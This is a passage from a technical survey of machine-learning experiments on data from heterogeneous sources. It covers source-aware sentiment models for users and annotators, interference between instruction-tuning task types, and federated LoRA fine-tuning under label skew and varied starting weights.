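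| Corrections in the model | IMDB | Yelp-2013 | Yelp-2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and products | 58.70% | 72.00% | 72.44% |
| Users only | 58.43% | 71.42% | 71.58% |
| Products only | 52.80% | 68.57% | 68.85% |
| Neither | 52.21% | 67.65% | 67.65% |

Removing the user corrections lowered the score by 3.4 to 5.9 points, while removing the product corrections lowered it by less than one. A product correction can encode that a film is good, but the review usually makes that clear. It is much harder to tell from the text whether a pleased reviewer will give eight points or ten. Without the word-prediction objective, M2A still beat the pooled model by 5.2 points on IMDB and by 1.7 and 2.6 points on the two Yelp sets, so that objective does not explain the gain from user corrections.

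### Annotators whose profiles identify them

Zhu and colleagues report a far larger gain. They fine-tuned BERT on a sentiment dataset in which four or five people rated each text on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. BERT trained on the pooled data predicted a person's rating correctly 49.1% of the time. When the prompt also included a profile of the annotator, accuracy was 90.5%. The profile covered age, race, Hispanic or Latino origin, where the person grew up, where they live now, region, income, education, employment, living situation, politics and gender. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which predict from the text alone, scored between 48.1% and 49.1%, no better than pooled training.

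Every test annotator also appears in the training data, so the test does not show that profiles help with new people. Zhu and colleagues list 59,235 training labels from 1,481 annotators and 1,419 test labels from 878 annotators. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,481 annotators for the full dataset of 60,654 labels, so the training set includes everyone in the dataset, with about 40 labels each.

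A profile with twelve entries also comes close to identifying one person. Orlikowski and colleagues used only age, gender, race and education, and some profiles still belonged to a single annotator, though the most common one belonged to 86. If five of the other eight entries each had four equally common, independent values, they would divide those 86 people among 1,024 combinations, and each person would have only about an 8% chance of sharing a full profile with somebody else. Real answers are uneven and correlated, so sharing must be more common than this, but most profiles probably still belong to one person.

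Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the model recognises individuals. They froze two pre-trained sentiment models and trained only a classifier on each one's output. With one of these models, adding the profile raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 43.1% to 43.9% and a small neural network's from 53.9% to 83.4%. A linear classifier can learn that one group gives higher ratings than another, whatever the text. Almost all of the gain came with the neural network, which can also memorise particular combinations of profile entries.

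Recognising the annotator does not by itself explain a score of 90.5%. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same data split and gave BERT learned information about each annotator, which raised its accuracy to 64.6%. Zhu and colleagues' profile scored 26 points higher, although in theory a profile cannot help more than knowing the annotator's identity. Zhu and colleagues trained for ten epochs with a learning rate of 0.00005, while Deng and colleagues trained for three epochs at 0.00001, which may account for part of the difference. No published comparison of the two methods under the same training settings explains the rest.

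The 90.5% is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how predictable annotators are after a model has seen dozens of their labels. It is closer to R_full than to the R_info that a developer could reach for a new annotator.

### Testing source-aware models on new people

Deng and colleagues' method gives the model a learned vector for each annotator, a vector that averages the labels the annotator gave to other examples, or both. They tested it on annotators seen in training and on new ones. The table shows BERT's accuracy with the version that worked best for annotators seen in training.

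| Task | Annotators | Familiar annotators: text only | Familiar: with vectors | New annotators: text only | New: with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 37.9% |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 82 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 1,059 | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Whether a statement follows from a text | 496 | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
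| Offensive tweets | 819 | 75.1% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 73.6% |

On all five tasks, the vectors raised accuracy for familiar annotators and lowered it for new ones. The sentiment task had both the largest gain and the largest loss. A model that has learned to rely on information about the annotator does worse than a text-only model when that information is missing or meaningless.

A profile, unlike a learned vector, is available for a person who is not in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a profile is enough to predict a person's judgements. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five tasks: rating texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment, and judging the safety of conversations with a chatbot. The model received the text alone, the text with the four-part profile, the text with an identification number for the annotator, or all three. They ran each combination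 of task and input with 30 random seeds.

On new texts labelled by annotators seen in training, the profile gave a small, consistent gain and the identification number a much larger one. Adding the profile to the number made no substantial difference. On new annotators, neither gave more than a negligible gain over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the model had mostly used the profile to identify individual annotators. Among the annotators seen in training, the gains from profiles were largest for people whose profile nobody else shared, and small or inconsistent for people with common profiles.

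Their profiles had only four entries, and all the annotators were from the United States, so richer descriptions might carry over better. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention a 2023 experiment in which profiles beat identification numbers. But researchers still split data by text, which does not test whether profiles help with new annotators. For example, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses different texts for training and testing but lets some annotators appear in both.

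In their Amazon reviews experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested the model on reviewers who were not in the training data. For each reviewer, the model received 20 of their other reviews without star ratings, rather than a profile, so that it could learn something from how the person writes. They used nomic-embed-text, which can read long inputs.

| Training on Amazon reviews | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers |
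|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 72.2% | 55.1% |
| Source-aware, with 20 unlabelled reviews | 73.4% | 56.4% |

The average gain of 1.2 points is about as large as the variation between the three pooled runs, and the gain at the 10th percentile is one review out of 75. The gain is probably real, because four further comparisons with frozen models also showed gains, of 0.2 to 1.1 points. Unlabelled reviews show what people buy and how they write, but little about how many stars they give a product they quite like.

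*Personalized LoRA for Human-Centered Text Understanding* (2024) set aside 229 IMDB users and 1,213 Yelp users, with about 44 reviews each, for experiments with few or no labelled examples per user.

M2A can also work from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues train a generic correction alongside the user and product corrections and push its predictions towards those of the source-aware model. With RoBERTa, the generic version scored 54.2% on IMDB, 1.2 points above the pooled model. That is about a sixth of the source-aware model's 7.3-point gain. On each of the two Yelp sets, the generic version gained 1.5 points, about a third of the source-aware model's gain.

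Even these shares may be too high for new users, because M2A's user corrections require the test users to appear in training. The generic version hides their identity but was still trained on their reviews. Part of its gain may also come from the word-prediction objective.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each review a randomly chosen correction, which lowered accuracy on IMDB to 47.3%, 5.7 points below the pooled model. Treating an unfamiliar user as a randomly chosen known one was therefore worse than treating all users alike. Averaging all the corrections lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on IMDB relative to the pooled model, and raised it by about one point on Yelp.

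### Mixing kinds of instruction data

Developers who fine-tune a model to follow instructions usually combine datasets of different tasks, such as coding, mathematics and dialogue. The source is then the type of task, which the model can normally identify from the prompt, so posterior drift matters less. But the number of training examples is limited, so adding more for one task leaves fewer for the others, and the model can learn habits from one task that harm its performance on another.

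In *DynamixSFT* (2025), one group of instruction datasets improved knowledge and reasoning, while another improved coding and mathematics. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) describes simple mixing rules as brittle. If datasets are weighted by size, for example, the largest sources can dominate, and small changes in the mixture can cause large changes in accuracy.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, measured such effects in 751 fine-tuning runs. They drew all the tasks from the same 110 papers about motor control, so that the tasks would differ mainly in what they require. GPT-5-mini turned passages into eight types of exercise, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and critiques of a study's methods. Each run trained on 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen types,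 which excluded the type used for testing.

For each test type, they fitted the accuracy of the runs with

accuracy = μ + Σ β_S z_S

where z_S is 1 if the mixture contained type S and 0 otherwise. Each β_S then estimates the effect of including type S. They report it relative to the average type, so a negative number means that replacing an average type with S lowers accuracy.

Including critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.7 points on Qwen3-32B and 9.6 points on Mistral-24B, relative to an average type. One type can also help another without benefiting in return. Definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, whereas multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Of the 28 pairs of types, three on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral-24B clearly had effects of opposite sign in the two directions.

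One harmful type can cancel most of the benefit of all the others. Siboni and Rostami compared a mixture of all seven remaining types with a mixture of only those with a positive estimated β.

| Qwen3-32B | Multi-hop questions | Critiques |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20% | 7% |
| All seven other types | 22% | 8% |
| Selected types | 34% | 16% |

They recorded their predictions before training on the selected mixtures. Across eight combinations of model, collection and test type, the predicted change was off by 2.3 points on average, while a prediction of no change was off by 6.2. Choosing the types whose text most resembled the test type worked less well, scoring 3 to 10 points below the selected mixture on multi-hop questions and critiques in single runs on the motor-control papers. Text that resembles the test type can still teach the model a harmful habit, which a similarity measure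 cannot detect.

The results also weaken a common argument for mixing as many tasks as possible. Accuracy on the reasoning tasks tended to rise with the number of types in the mixture, but that number is the sum of the z_S, so the rise shows only that the average type helps. On Qwen3-32B, the choice of types explained 77% of the variation in accuracy, whereas the number of types explained 11%. In another 2026 experiment, which Siboni and Rostami cite, the best number of tasks grew with the number of training examples.

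Specialising lowered scores on the other tasks, where the selected mixtures averaged 2.4 points below the full mixture. In all six comparisons on the motor-control papers, a model trained on only the most helpful type scored within 2.4 points of the selected mixture on the test type, but the selected mixtures scored 2.7 points higher on the other tasks. Most of these comparisons use one run per mixture.

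Some of the effect may come from the amount of data rather than the kind, because a mixture of fewer types contains more examples of each. A type of training data could also raise the score by teaching the expected format, because an answer counts as correct if its text is similar enough to a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini. When Siboni and Rostami counted only single-sentence answers, the two largest gains survived, but two others disappeared or reversed. The estimates also matched poorly on a second, much smaller collection of medical abstracts. A developer would therefore need to repeat the measurement for new data, which took Siboni and Rostami 24 runs per model.

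They also found that order alone could change accuracy when the mixture contained a harmful type, which agrees with Chen's experiments on conflicting conventions.

### When pooling beats separation

Pooling has the clearest advantage when sources agree on the labels and none has much data, as with the review categories. Separate training can do better when a source has enough examples of its own and data from the other sources conflicts with them, as it did for Persian in Bokaei and colleagues' hate-speech experiments.

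Individual annotators usually label too few examples to train their own models and disagree too much for one shared rule to fit them all. In the sentiment data, for example, Deng and colleagues report that always predicting an annotator's most common training label, without reading the text, is right 49.5% of the time. Their pooled BERT, which reads the text but does not know the annotator, is right 47.1% of the time. Using both the text and information about the annotator raises accuracy to 64.6%.

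This works only if the model shares most of what it learns across people. D3G, which Zhu and colleagues tested, trains a separate output layer for each training source and weights these layers by how well they match the new source's description. It scored 54.2% on the sentiment data, only five points above pooled training, and 71.8% on the Amazon reviews, slightly below pooled training. With about 40 labels per annotator, each output layer has little training data.

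For people already in the training data, source-aware training added about 2 to 17 points in Deng and colleagues' experiments and 4 to 7 points in Zhang and colleagues' RoBERTa experiments. For new people, its measured effect ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of just over 1. A developer whose users are all new can therefore expect roughly the pooled model's accuracy, unless those users can first label some examples.

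## Experiments that divide a dataset unevenly among clients

Researchers who study federated fine-tuning rarely have real clients' data, let alone an IID version of it for comparison. Most divide a public dataset unevenly among simulated clients and compare the trained model with one trained on an even division of the same examples.

### Three ways to make clients differ

The simplest method sets each client's label shares by hand. Ghiasvand, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-Efficient and Tensorized Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, did this for three clients. If 1,200 film reviews were half positive and half negative, their shares would give each client these numbers of positive and negative reviews:

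| Client | IID | Mild skew | Severe skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 and 200 | 60 and 340 | 20 and 380 |
| 2 | 200 and 200 | 340 and 60 | 380 and 20 |
| 3 | 200 and 200 | 200 and 200 | 200 and 200 |

Under severe skew, client 1 lowers its loss by favouring "negative" for ambiguous reviews, while client 2 does so by favouring "positive". Their models become less alike during local training, even though a review's label does not depend on which client holds it.

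A Dirichlet partition draws the shares at random instead. Each client's label shares come from the distribution Dir(αp), where p lists the labels' shares in the whole dataset, and the client then receives examples in those proportions. On average, a client's share of a label equals the overall share, and the variance around it is p(1 − p)/(α + 1). With two equally common labels, this gives:

| α | Standard deviation of a client's positive share | Clients with at least 95% of one label |
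|---|---|---|
| Infinite (IID) | 0 points | None |
| 10 | 15 points | Almost none |
| 1 | 35 points | 29% |
| 0.5 | 41 points | 51% |
| 0.1 | 48 points | 87% |

The third method gives each client its own domain or language. In *FedLoVA*, for example, Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026) gave one client English Amazon reviews, another German ones and a third Chinese ones.

Some tasks have no fixed set of labels to skew, so researchers create classes to partition by. In *FeDeRA*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2024) sorted the questions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, into 30 clusters and ran a Dirichlet partition over the clusters. For another collection, they used the six source datasets as classes. Partitions like these resemble covariate shift more than label skew, since clients get different kinds of questions but the right answer to a given question is the same for every client.

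### The IID control

An IID control run divides the same examples at random among the same number of clients and keeps the model, the number of local steps and the number of rounds unchanged. Both runs then have the other drawbacks of federated training, such as the error from averaging LoRA's two factors separately, so the difference between their results estimates the effect of the uneven split.

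Comparing a skewed federated run with pooled training does not separate the effect of the skew from the effect of keeping the data on separate clients. Comparing two federated methods on skewed data shows which one does better, but not how much the skew worsens either method's results.

### Accuracy lost under label skew

Four studies report both runs for ordinary LoRA on classification, including one by Ghiasvand and colleagues and one by Khazaei and colleagues. *Resource-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used 80 small physical computers for training. *FedPFT* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2024) used 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round.

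These experiments used the same few English datasets. The task in SST-2 is to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive, in QNLI whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, in QQP whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in MNLI whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI is the only one of the four with three labels.

| Study | Model | Clients | Local training per round | Skew | Accuracy lost by LoRA, in points |
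|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DeBERTa-large | 80 | One epoch | α = 0.1 | QQP 4.9, MNLI at least 2.2 |
| Peng and colleagues | BERT-base | 100, 10 per round | One epoch | α = 1 | SST-2 1.0, QNLI 1.1 |
| Peng and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | 100, 10 per round | One epoch | α = 1 | SST-2 0.6, QNLI 0.6 |
| Khazaei and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 3 | 10 steps | α = 0.5 | SST-2 1.2, MNLI 0.7 |
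| Ghiasvand and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 3 | 10 steps | Shares of 95/5, or 90/5/5 for MNLI | SST-2 0.1, QQP 1.0, QNLI 2.4, MNLI 4.9 |

All the losses are under 5 points, about half are 1 point or less, and they grow with the skew. Peng and colleagues' LoRA models lost at most half a point at α = 10. In Ghiasvand and colleagues' experiment, LoRA lost nothing on MNLI when each client had 60% of one label and 4.9 points when each had 90%. The LoRA figures for that experiment come from an earlier paper on FFA-LoRA.

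Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance. Khazaei and colleagues' MNLI accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across five random seeds, more than the 0.7 points lost. They also stopped the IID run at 700 rounds, when it began to overfit, but continued the skewed run to 1,000.

In theory, label skew does little harm where the text leaves little doubt about the label. Consistent with this, SST-2 has the highest accuracy of the tasks in Ghiasvand and colleagues' experiment and loses the least accuracy. But QQP has the lowest accuracy and loses only 1 point, so doubt about the label cannot fully explain the losses.

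Liu and colleagues' method, HierFedLoRA, reduced the loss on QQP from 4.9 to 2.7 points. It groups devices so that each group's combined data are close to IID, and averages the models within each group several times before averaging across groups. Three other methods lost 3.2 to 3.7 points. Two of them, FlexLoRA and HetLoRA, lost less than ordinary LoRA, although they adjust LoRA's rank to each device's hardware and don't address differences in data.

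Another of their experiments points to client drift as a cause. They divided SST-2 among 100 devices with α = 0.1, arranged the devices into ten near-IID groups, and varied how many times each group averaged its models per round. Compared with averaging once, averaging twice raised final accuracy by 0.2 points, five times by 1.9 and ten times by 2.1. Each device kept the same data, and only the local training between averages became shorter. Without the same test on IID data, though, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from reducing the harm of skew and how much from frequent averaging in general.

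The extra averaging raised traffic by 7%, 43% and 114%. Grouping also requires the server to know each device's label distribution, which some clients may regard as private.

### A 27-point loss with two causes mixed together

Accuracy fell much further in Ghiasvand and colleagues' main experiment, but the number of clients rose along with the heterogeneity. LoRA's accuracy on QQP was 85.9% with 3 IID clients, 81.2% with 20 clients under "mild" heterogeneity and 59.0% with 50 clients under "severe" heterogeneity. Guessing would score 50%. Each client took 20 local steps per round. The drop therefore includes the effect of having more clients, which can't be separated from the effect of heterogeneity because there was no run with 50 IID clients.

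LoRA's collapse probably has more to do with how it trains and averages its factors than with the skew itself. In the same comparison, RoLoRA, which trains LoRA's A and B matrices in alternate rounds, scored 85.7% with 3 clients and 85.2% with 50. If the clients' data had conflicted badly enough to ruin a shared model, RoLoRA's score should have dropped too. These runs used a rank of 2, while the three-client runs in the table used 8.

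Ghiasvand and colleagues' own method, FedTT+, trains small added layers whose weight matrices are stored as chains of much smaller arrays. In each round, clients train only a few of these arrays and keep identical frozen copies of the rest, which reduces the averaging error in the same way as FFA-LoRA's frozen matrix. In the controlled three-client experiment, FedTT+ lost 0.9 points on MNLI, while LoRA lost 4.9.

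### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Yan and colleagues compared LoRA with training all the weights on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on 20 topics. They divided the posts among 100 clients with α = 0.1, and 10 clients per round trained for one epoch each. Their own method, FeDeRA, is LoRA with B and A initialised from the strongest directions of each pre-trained matrix, while the rest of the matrix stays frozen. The table shows accuracy averaged over five seeds.

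| Model and method | 200 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, all weights | 79.6% | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| RoBERTa, LoRA | 73.2% | 78.0% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa, FeDeRA | 77.2% | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| DeBERTaV3, all weights | 76.5% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| DeBERTaV3, LoRA | 50.4% | 73.0% | 80.2% |
| DeBERTaV3, FeDeRA | 76.9% | 82.6% | 84.4% |

Much of LoRA's disadvantage comes from slower convergence. On DeBERTaV3, LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 26 points after 200 rounds but by 4 points after 1,000, so a short experiment can overstate the lasting loss.

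These figures have no IID control, so some of the gap may come from LoRA learning more slowly on any data. Yan and colleagues also varied α for RoBERTa on the same dataset. All methods did worse as skew increased, but full fine-tuning stayed much more stable than LoRA. This supports the view that LoRA is more sensitive to skew, at least on this dataset.

LoRA is still faster than full fine-tuning where bandwidth is scarce. Over Wi-Fi, communication took about 110 seconds per round with full fine-tuning and 1.7 seconds with LoRA. RoBERTa reached 79.2% accuracy in 13.2 hours with full fine-tuning, 1.2 hours with LoRA and about half an hour with FeDeRA.

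Liu and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they independently tested a method with the same kind of starting point as FeDeRA. It lost 3.7 points on QQP, while ordinary LoRA lost 4.9.

### Sharing only the value projection

Khazaei and colleagues ask which parts of a LoRA correction clients should share. In a language model's attention layers, each token gathers information from other tokens. The query projection, a weight matrix, helps determine how much attention each of those other tokens gets, and the value projection determines what information they pass on. LoRA usually corrects both. In Khazaei and colleagues' method, FedLoVA, each client also trains both corrections, but it sends the server only the value corrections and keeps the query corrections.

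If the attention weights stay fixed, a layer's output is linear in its value matrix, so averaging the clients' value matrices averages their outputs. The query matrix acts through a softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into attention weights, so averaging query matrices doesn't necessarily average the outputs. Value corrections also learned faster when Khazaei and colleagues trained each kind of correction alone, needing 3.3 times fewer rounds than query corrections to reach the same accuracy on SST-2 and 2.4 times fewer on MNLI.

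| Division among three clients | Dataset | LoRA, sharing everything | FedLoVA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | MNLI | 88.15% | 88.57% | 0.42 |
| α = 1 | MNLI | 87.46% | 88.51% | 1.05 |
| α = 0.5 | MNLI | 87.48% | 88.04% | 0.56 |
| IID | SST-2 | 95.37% | 95.68% | 0.31 |
| α = 1 | SST-2 | 94.57% | 95.06% | 0.49 |
| α = 0.5 | SST-2 | 94.15% | 94.45% | 0.30 |
| One language each | Amazon reviews | 68.90% | 70.18% | 1.28 |

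FedLoVA's advantage is about as large on IID data as at α = 0.5, so most of it seems to have little to do with label skew. Its saving in communication is clearer, since it sends half as much per round as LoRA, which needed 2.0 to 3.3 times as much total traffic to reach a set accuracy.

The result for languages is harder to interpret. The best and worst of six methods differed by 2.4 points, but Khazaei and colleagues did not test a random mixture of the three languages among the clients, so the effect of separating the languages on accuracy is unknown. They used the same settings as for the English tasks, where the model was RoBERTa-large, which was trained mainly on English text. Its weakness in Chinese could therefore explain part of the low accuracy.

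FedLoVA also produces a different model for each client, because clients never share their query corrections. It is partly a source-aware method, and a client that joins after training has no query correction.

The learning rate can matter more than any of these differences. When Khazaei and colleagues shared only the query corrections, doubling the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.01 cut MNLI accuracy from 86.4% to 37.6%. Comparing skewed and IID data can therefore be misleading if the learning rate suits only one of them.

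### Program repair, where skew did no visible harm

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *When Fine-Tuning LLMs Meets Data Privacy*, found no such loss when they trained models to fix faulty programs. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 15 billion parameters on 1,239 faulty C++ programs that 427 programmers had submitted to a teaching website. They made clients differ in coding style (measured with 23 attributes), complexity (measured by the number of separate passages the fix changed) or embeddings (the numerical representations that a model computes from code and its description).

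None of these divisions had a significant effect compared with homogeneous data. Luo and colleagues even report gains of up to 18.4% in the share of problems solved within ten attempts. That gain is probably relative to the models before fine-tuning, because the best gain in their basic federated experiment is 16.6%. If so, the improvement due to heterogeneity is at most a few percent, and that estimate comes from comparing the best results of two sets of runs.

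The type of skew may be one reason for the lack of harm. Luo and colleagues left out label skew because program repair has no fixed labels. Differences in style are mostly covariate shift, since whether a fix is correct does not depend on who wrote the faulty program, so one model can be right for every client. A client also cannot lower its loss by favouring a common label, as the clients with 95% negative reviews could.

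The task may also matter. A model that writes code has to produce hundreds of tokens that follow the same grammar for every client, so much of what the clients learn is shared. In Yan and colleagues' question-answering experiment, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by about 4 F1 points after 100 rounds on clustered SQuAD questions. This is weak evidence that generation alone does not remove the problem, because the task was to extract an answer from a passage and the experiment had no IID control.

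The evaluation could also have missed a real loss because it used only 163 Java problems. If a model solves about half of them, the standard error of its score is about 4 points, so a loss as large as LoRA's 4.9 points on QQP could easily go unnoticed. Testing two models on the same problems reduces this noise, but probably not enough to detect a loss of 1 point. The test also uses a different language from the training data, so a model that had learned a client's C++ habits would score little higher for it.

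The size of the test and the type of skew seem the most likely explanations, but the experiment cannot separate them. A larger test on held-out C++ programs by the same programmers would help distinguish them. The result does justify the narrower conclusion that companies whose code differs mainly in style need not expect federated training to fail.

### Averaging as an ensemble

Luo and colleagues also found that federated training could match pooled training. Averaging alone can produce such a gain by removing random errors, as an ensemble does when it averages its models' predictions, so the result does not show that the model has learned from every client's domain.

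Suppose client k finishes local training with weights w\* + dₖ + eₖ. Here w\* is the best shared model, dₖ is the shift caused by the client's unusual data, and eₖ is a random error with variance σ², caused by the client's few examples and their order. If N clients have equal weight and independent errors, the expected squared distance of the average from w\* is

‖mean of dₖ‖² + σ²/N

With ten clients and σ² = 1, if half the clients have a shift of +1 and the other half −1, each client's own model has an expected squared error of 2, and the average of the ten models has an error of 0.1. If the data are IID and every shift is zero, each client's own model has an error of 1, and the average again has 0.1. Averaging reduces the error more than twice as much with the skewed data, although the averaged model is equally good in both cases. A large improvement over the clients' own models may therefore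 show only that those models were poor.

The calculation assumes that the shifts cancel, which requires clients to approach their own optima at similar speeds, as in the two-client example with equal curvatures. It also assumes that the clients' models are close enough for their average to be a good model. Choi and Kim's experiment, in which averaged copies outscored joint training, is consistent with these assumptions.

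An IID control with the same number of clients can distinguish the two explanations. If dividing the data randomly produces an equally good federated model, the gain does not depend on the clients having different domains. Testing the shared model separately on each domain would also help, because adaptation should raise accuracy most in the domains that need it.

### What alpha leaves out

α sets only how widely label shares vary across clients, though papers often report it as a measure of how non-IID a dataset is. The same α can also produce different amounts of variation, depending on how the researcher uses it. Liu et al., Peng et al. and Yan et al. all multiply α by each label's overall share. Other partitions give every label the full value of α, which makes the division much less uneven when there are many labels.

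With 20 equally common labels and α = 0.5, the chance that two random examples from the same client share a label is 68% under the first convention and 14% under the second, compared with 5% for IID data. Two papers could therefore both report α = 0.5 but have very different label skew.

The number of clients per round also affects how far the label mixture strays from the overall one. With two equally common labels and α = 1, the share of positive examples among 10 equal-sized clients typically differs from the overall share by 11 percentage points, compared with 5 among 50 clients. Each round therefore pulls the shared model towards a different mixture, and the pull is stronger when fewer clients take part.

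Khazaei and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy can also change a great deal when α is fixed at 0.5 and only the number of clients varies.

| LoRA, α = 0.5 | 3 clients | 10 clients | 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.5% | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| SST-2 | 94.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |

On SST-2, ten clients with skewed data did better than three with IID data, which reached 95.4% accuracy. On MNLI, accuracy fell and then rose. More clients could help by averaging out more random error or by processing more examples per round. Either way, comparing a skewed run with an IID run that has a different number of clients gives only weak evidence about the effect of skew.

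Researchers also select the values of α they use in published experiments. For each dataset, Yan and colleagues chose the smallest α that did not seriously impede any method's convergence, and these values ranged from 0.01 to 1. Their tables therefore exclude the divisions on which training would have failed, and two of their datasets would not be equally difficult at the same α.

### Simulated clients and real ones

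Posterior drift is almost absent from these partitions. Each pair of Quora questions has one label in the dataset and keeps it whichever simulated client receives the pair. Dividing a dataset by label can make clients prefer different labels for ambiguous texts, but it cannot create disagreements that the dataset does not contain. Results such as a 1-point drop on SST-2 are therefore weak evidence about tasks that depend on personal judgement, such as predicting star ratings.

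A random division also scatters each writer's texts across many clients. Examples on a real phone share an author's vocabulary, habits and interests, while examples on a simulated client may share only a label. Label partitions can therefore make clients differ too much in their label proportions and too little in their language and topics, so an experiment could overstate or understate the effect of real differences between users. At α = 0.1, 87% of clients in a two-label task have almost nothing but one label, which may be far more extreme than the label proportions among users of a particular product.

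On real phones, data can also be linked to hardware and time of day. Liu and colleagues used 80 devices with unequal computing power, but they assigned the data by a Dirichlet draw and changed the devices' power settings at random during training, so a device's speed was unrelated to its data.

Finally, most of these studies score the shared model on the dataset's standard test set, whose label mixture resembles that of the whole dataset. The score therefore does not measure the model's accuracy for the worst-served client or for a person whose data was not used in training. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated heterogeneous data because privacy constraints kept them from gathering natural examples, such as personal conversations.

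## Experiments that vary the starting weights and the size of the model

In theory, differences between clients do less harm when training starts near a good solution and the loss curves gently around it. Pre-trained weights may provide both. Testing whether pre-training protects against non-IID data requires four federated runs of the same model: random and pre-trained starting weights, each with IID and non-IID clients. Pre-training protects if the gap between the IID and non-IID runs is smaller from the pre-trained start. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show this, because pre-training raises accuracy on IID data too.

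### Random and pre-trained starts on text and images

In *Where to Begin?*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on two text and two image datasets. The last two columns below give the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, at the start of training. This eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in its most curved direction.

| Dataset | Task | Training clients | Curvature, random start | Curvature, pre-trained start |
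|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Predict the next word | 10,815 users | 185 | 151 |
| Reddit | Predict the next word | 9,403 users | 1,310 | 647 |
| FEMNIST | Recognise handwritten characters | 3,150 writers | 356 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify photographs | 100 simulated clients, α = 0.1 | 4,843 | 662 |

The text models were DistilGPT2, a shortened GPT-2 with about 80 million weights, and CharLM, a small model that builds words from characters. Nguyen and colleagues combined five ways of training on the clients with three ways of updating the server's model to get 15 variants of federated training. Some of the client procedures, such as FedProx, correct for differences between clients. The server applied the average update directly, added momentum, or used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

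The variants finished much closer together when they started from pre-trained weights than from random weights, and their ranking changed. With pre-trained weights, using Adam on the server mattered more than any of the corrections for heterogeneity. A ranking of federated methods trained from random weights may therefore be weak evidence of how they rank in fine-tuning.

For the IID control, Nguyen and colleagues used Adam on the server and ordinary gradient steps on the clients, with one pass over each client's data per round. The gap between IID and non-IID clients was much smaller when training started from pre-trained weights, and they conclude that pre-training can recover most of the accuracy lost to heterogeneity. The result holds for both images and text, and in the text datasets each client holds one real person's writing.

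The evidence for why pre-trained weights help comes mostly from images. Only the CIFAR-10 experiments showed that clients could train for more epochs per round without lowering the final accuracy. Gradient diversity, a ratio that is 1 when clients' updates are perpendicular and lower when they agree, was also measured on CIFAR-10. The updates were almost perpendicular when training started from random weights and much more alike when it started from pre-trained weights. The pre-trained model also started closer to its final weights.

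The direct evidence about why pre-training helps text models is the change in the curvature of the loss, which fell much less on text than on images. Pre-training divided the curvature by 13.5 on FEMNIST and 7.3 on CIFAR-10, but by only 2.0 on Reddit and 1.2 on Stack Overflow. In the standard convergence bound for FedAvg, the heterogeneity term grows with the cube root of the curvature, so these changes would shrink it by about 21% on Reddit and 7% on Stack Overflow. Halving the distance from the starting weights to the solution would shrink it by 60%. These figures are rough because the bound assumes convex losses and a curvature limit that holds everywhere, but they suggest that pre-training helps text models mainly by starting them nearer to a solution.

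A lower starting loss does not explain why pre-trained models converge faster, at least for images. On FEMNIST, the image model ResNet-18 converged faster from pre-trained weights than from random ones, even though its starting loss was higher (6.58 versus 4.17).

### One language per client

*Pretrained Models for Multilingual Federated Learning* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2022) compares pooled training, federated training with the texts divided randomly among clients, and federated training in which each client holds one language. One task is to fill in hidden words in records of the European Parliament or the United Nations. It is scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Another task is to sort news articles into ten categories.

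| Task | Start | Pooled | Federated, random division | Federated, one language each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 8 languages (perplexity) | Random | 7.9 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| | Pre-trained | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| United Nations, 6 languages (perplexity) | Random | 5.9 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| | Pre-trained | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| News, 5 languages (accuracy) | Random | 80.4% | 81.8% | 74.4% |
| | Pre-trained | 88.1% | 88.3% | 86.7% |

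When training started from random weights, separating the languages roughly doubled the perplexity and lowered accuracy on news by 7.4 points. With pre-trained weights, accuracy on news fell by an average of 1.6 points across the five languages, and the drop on the parliamentary text disappeared. The drop on news was 4.6 points for Russian and 0.7 to 1.5 points for the other four languages.

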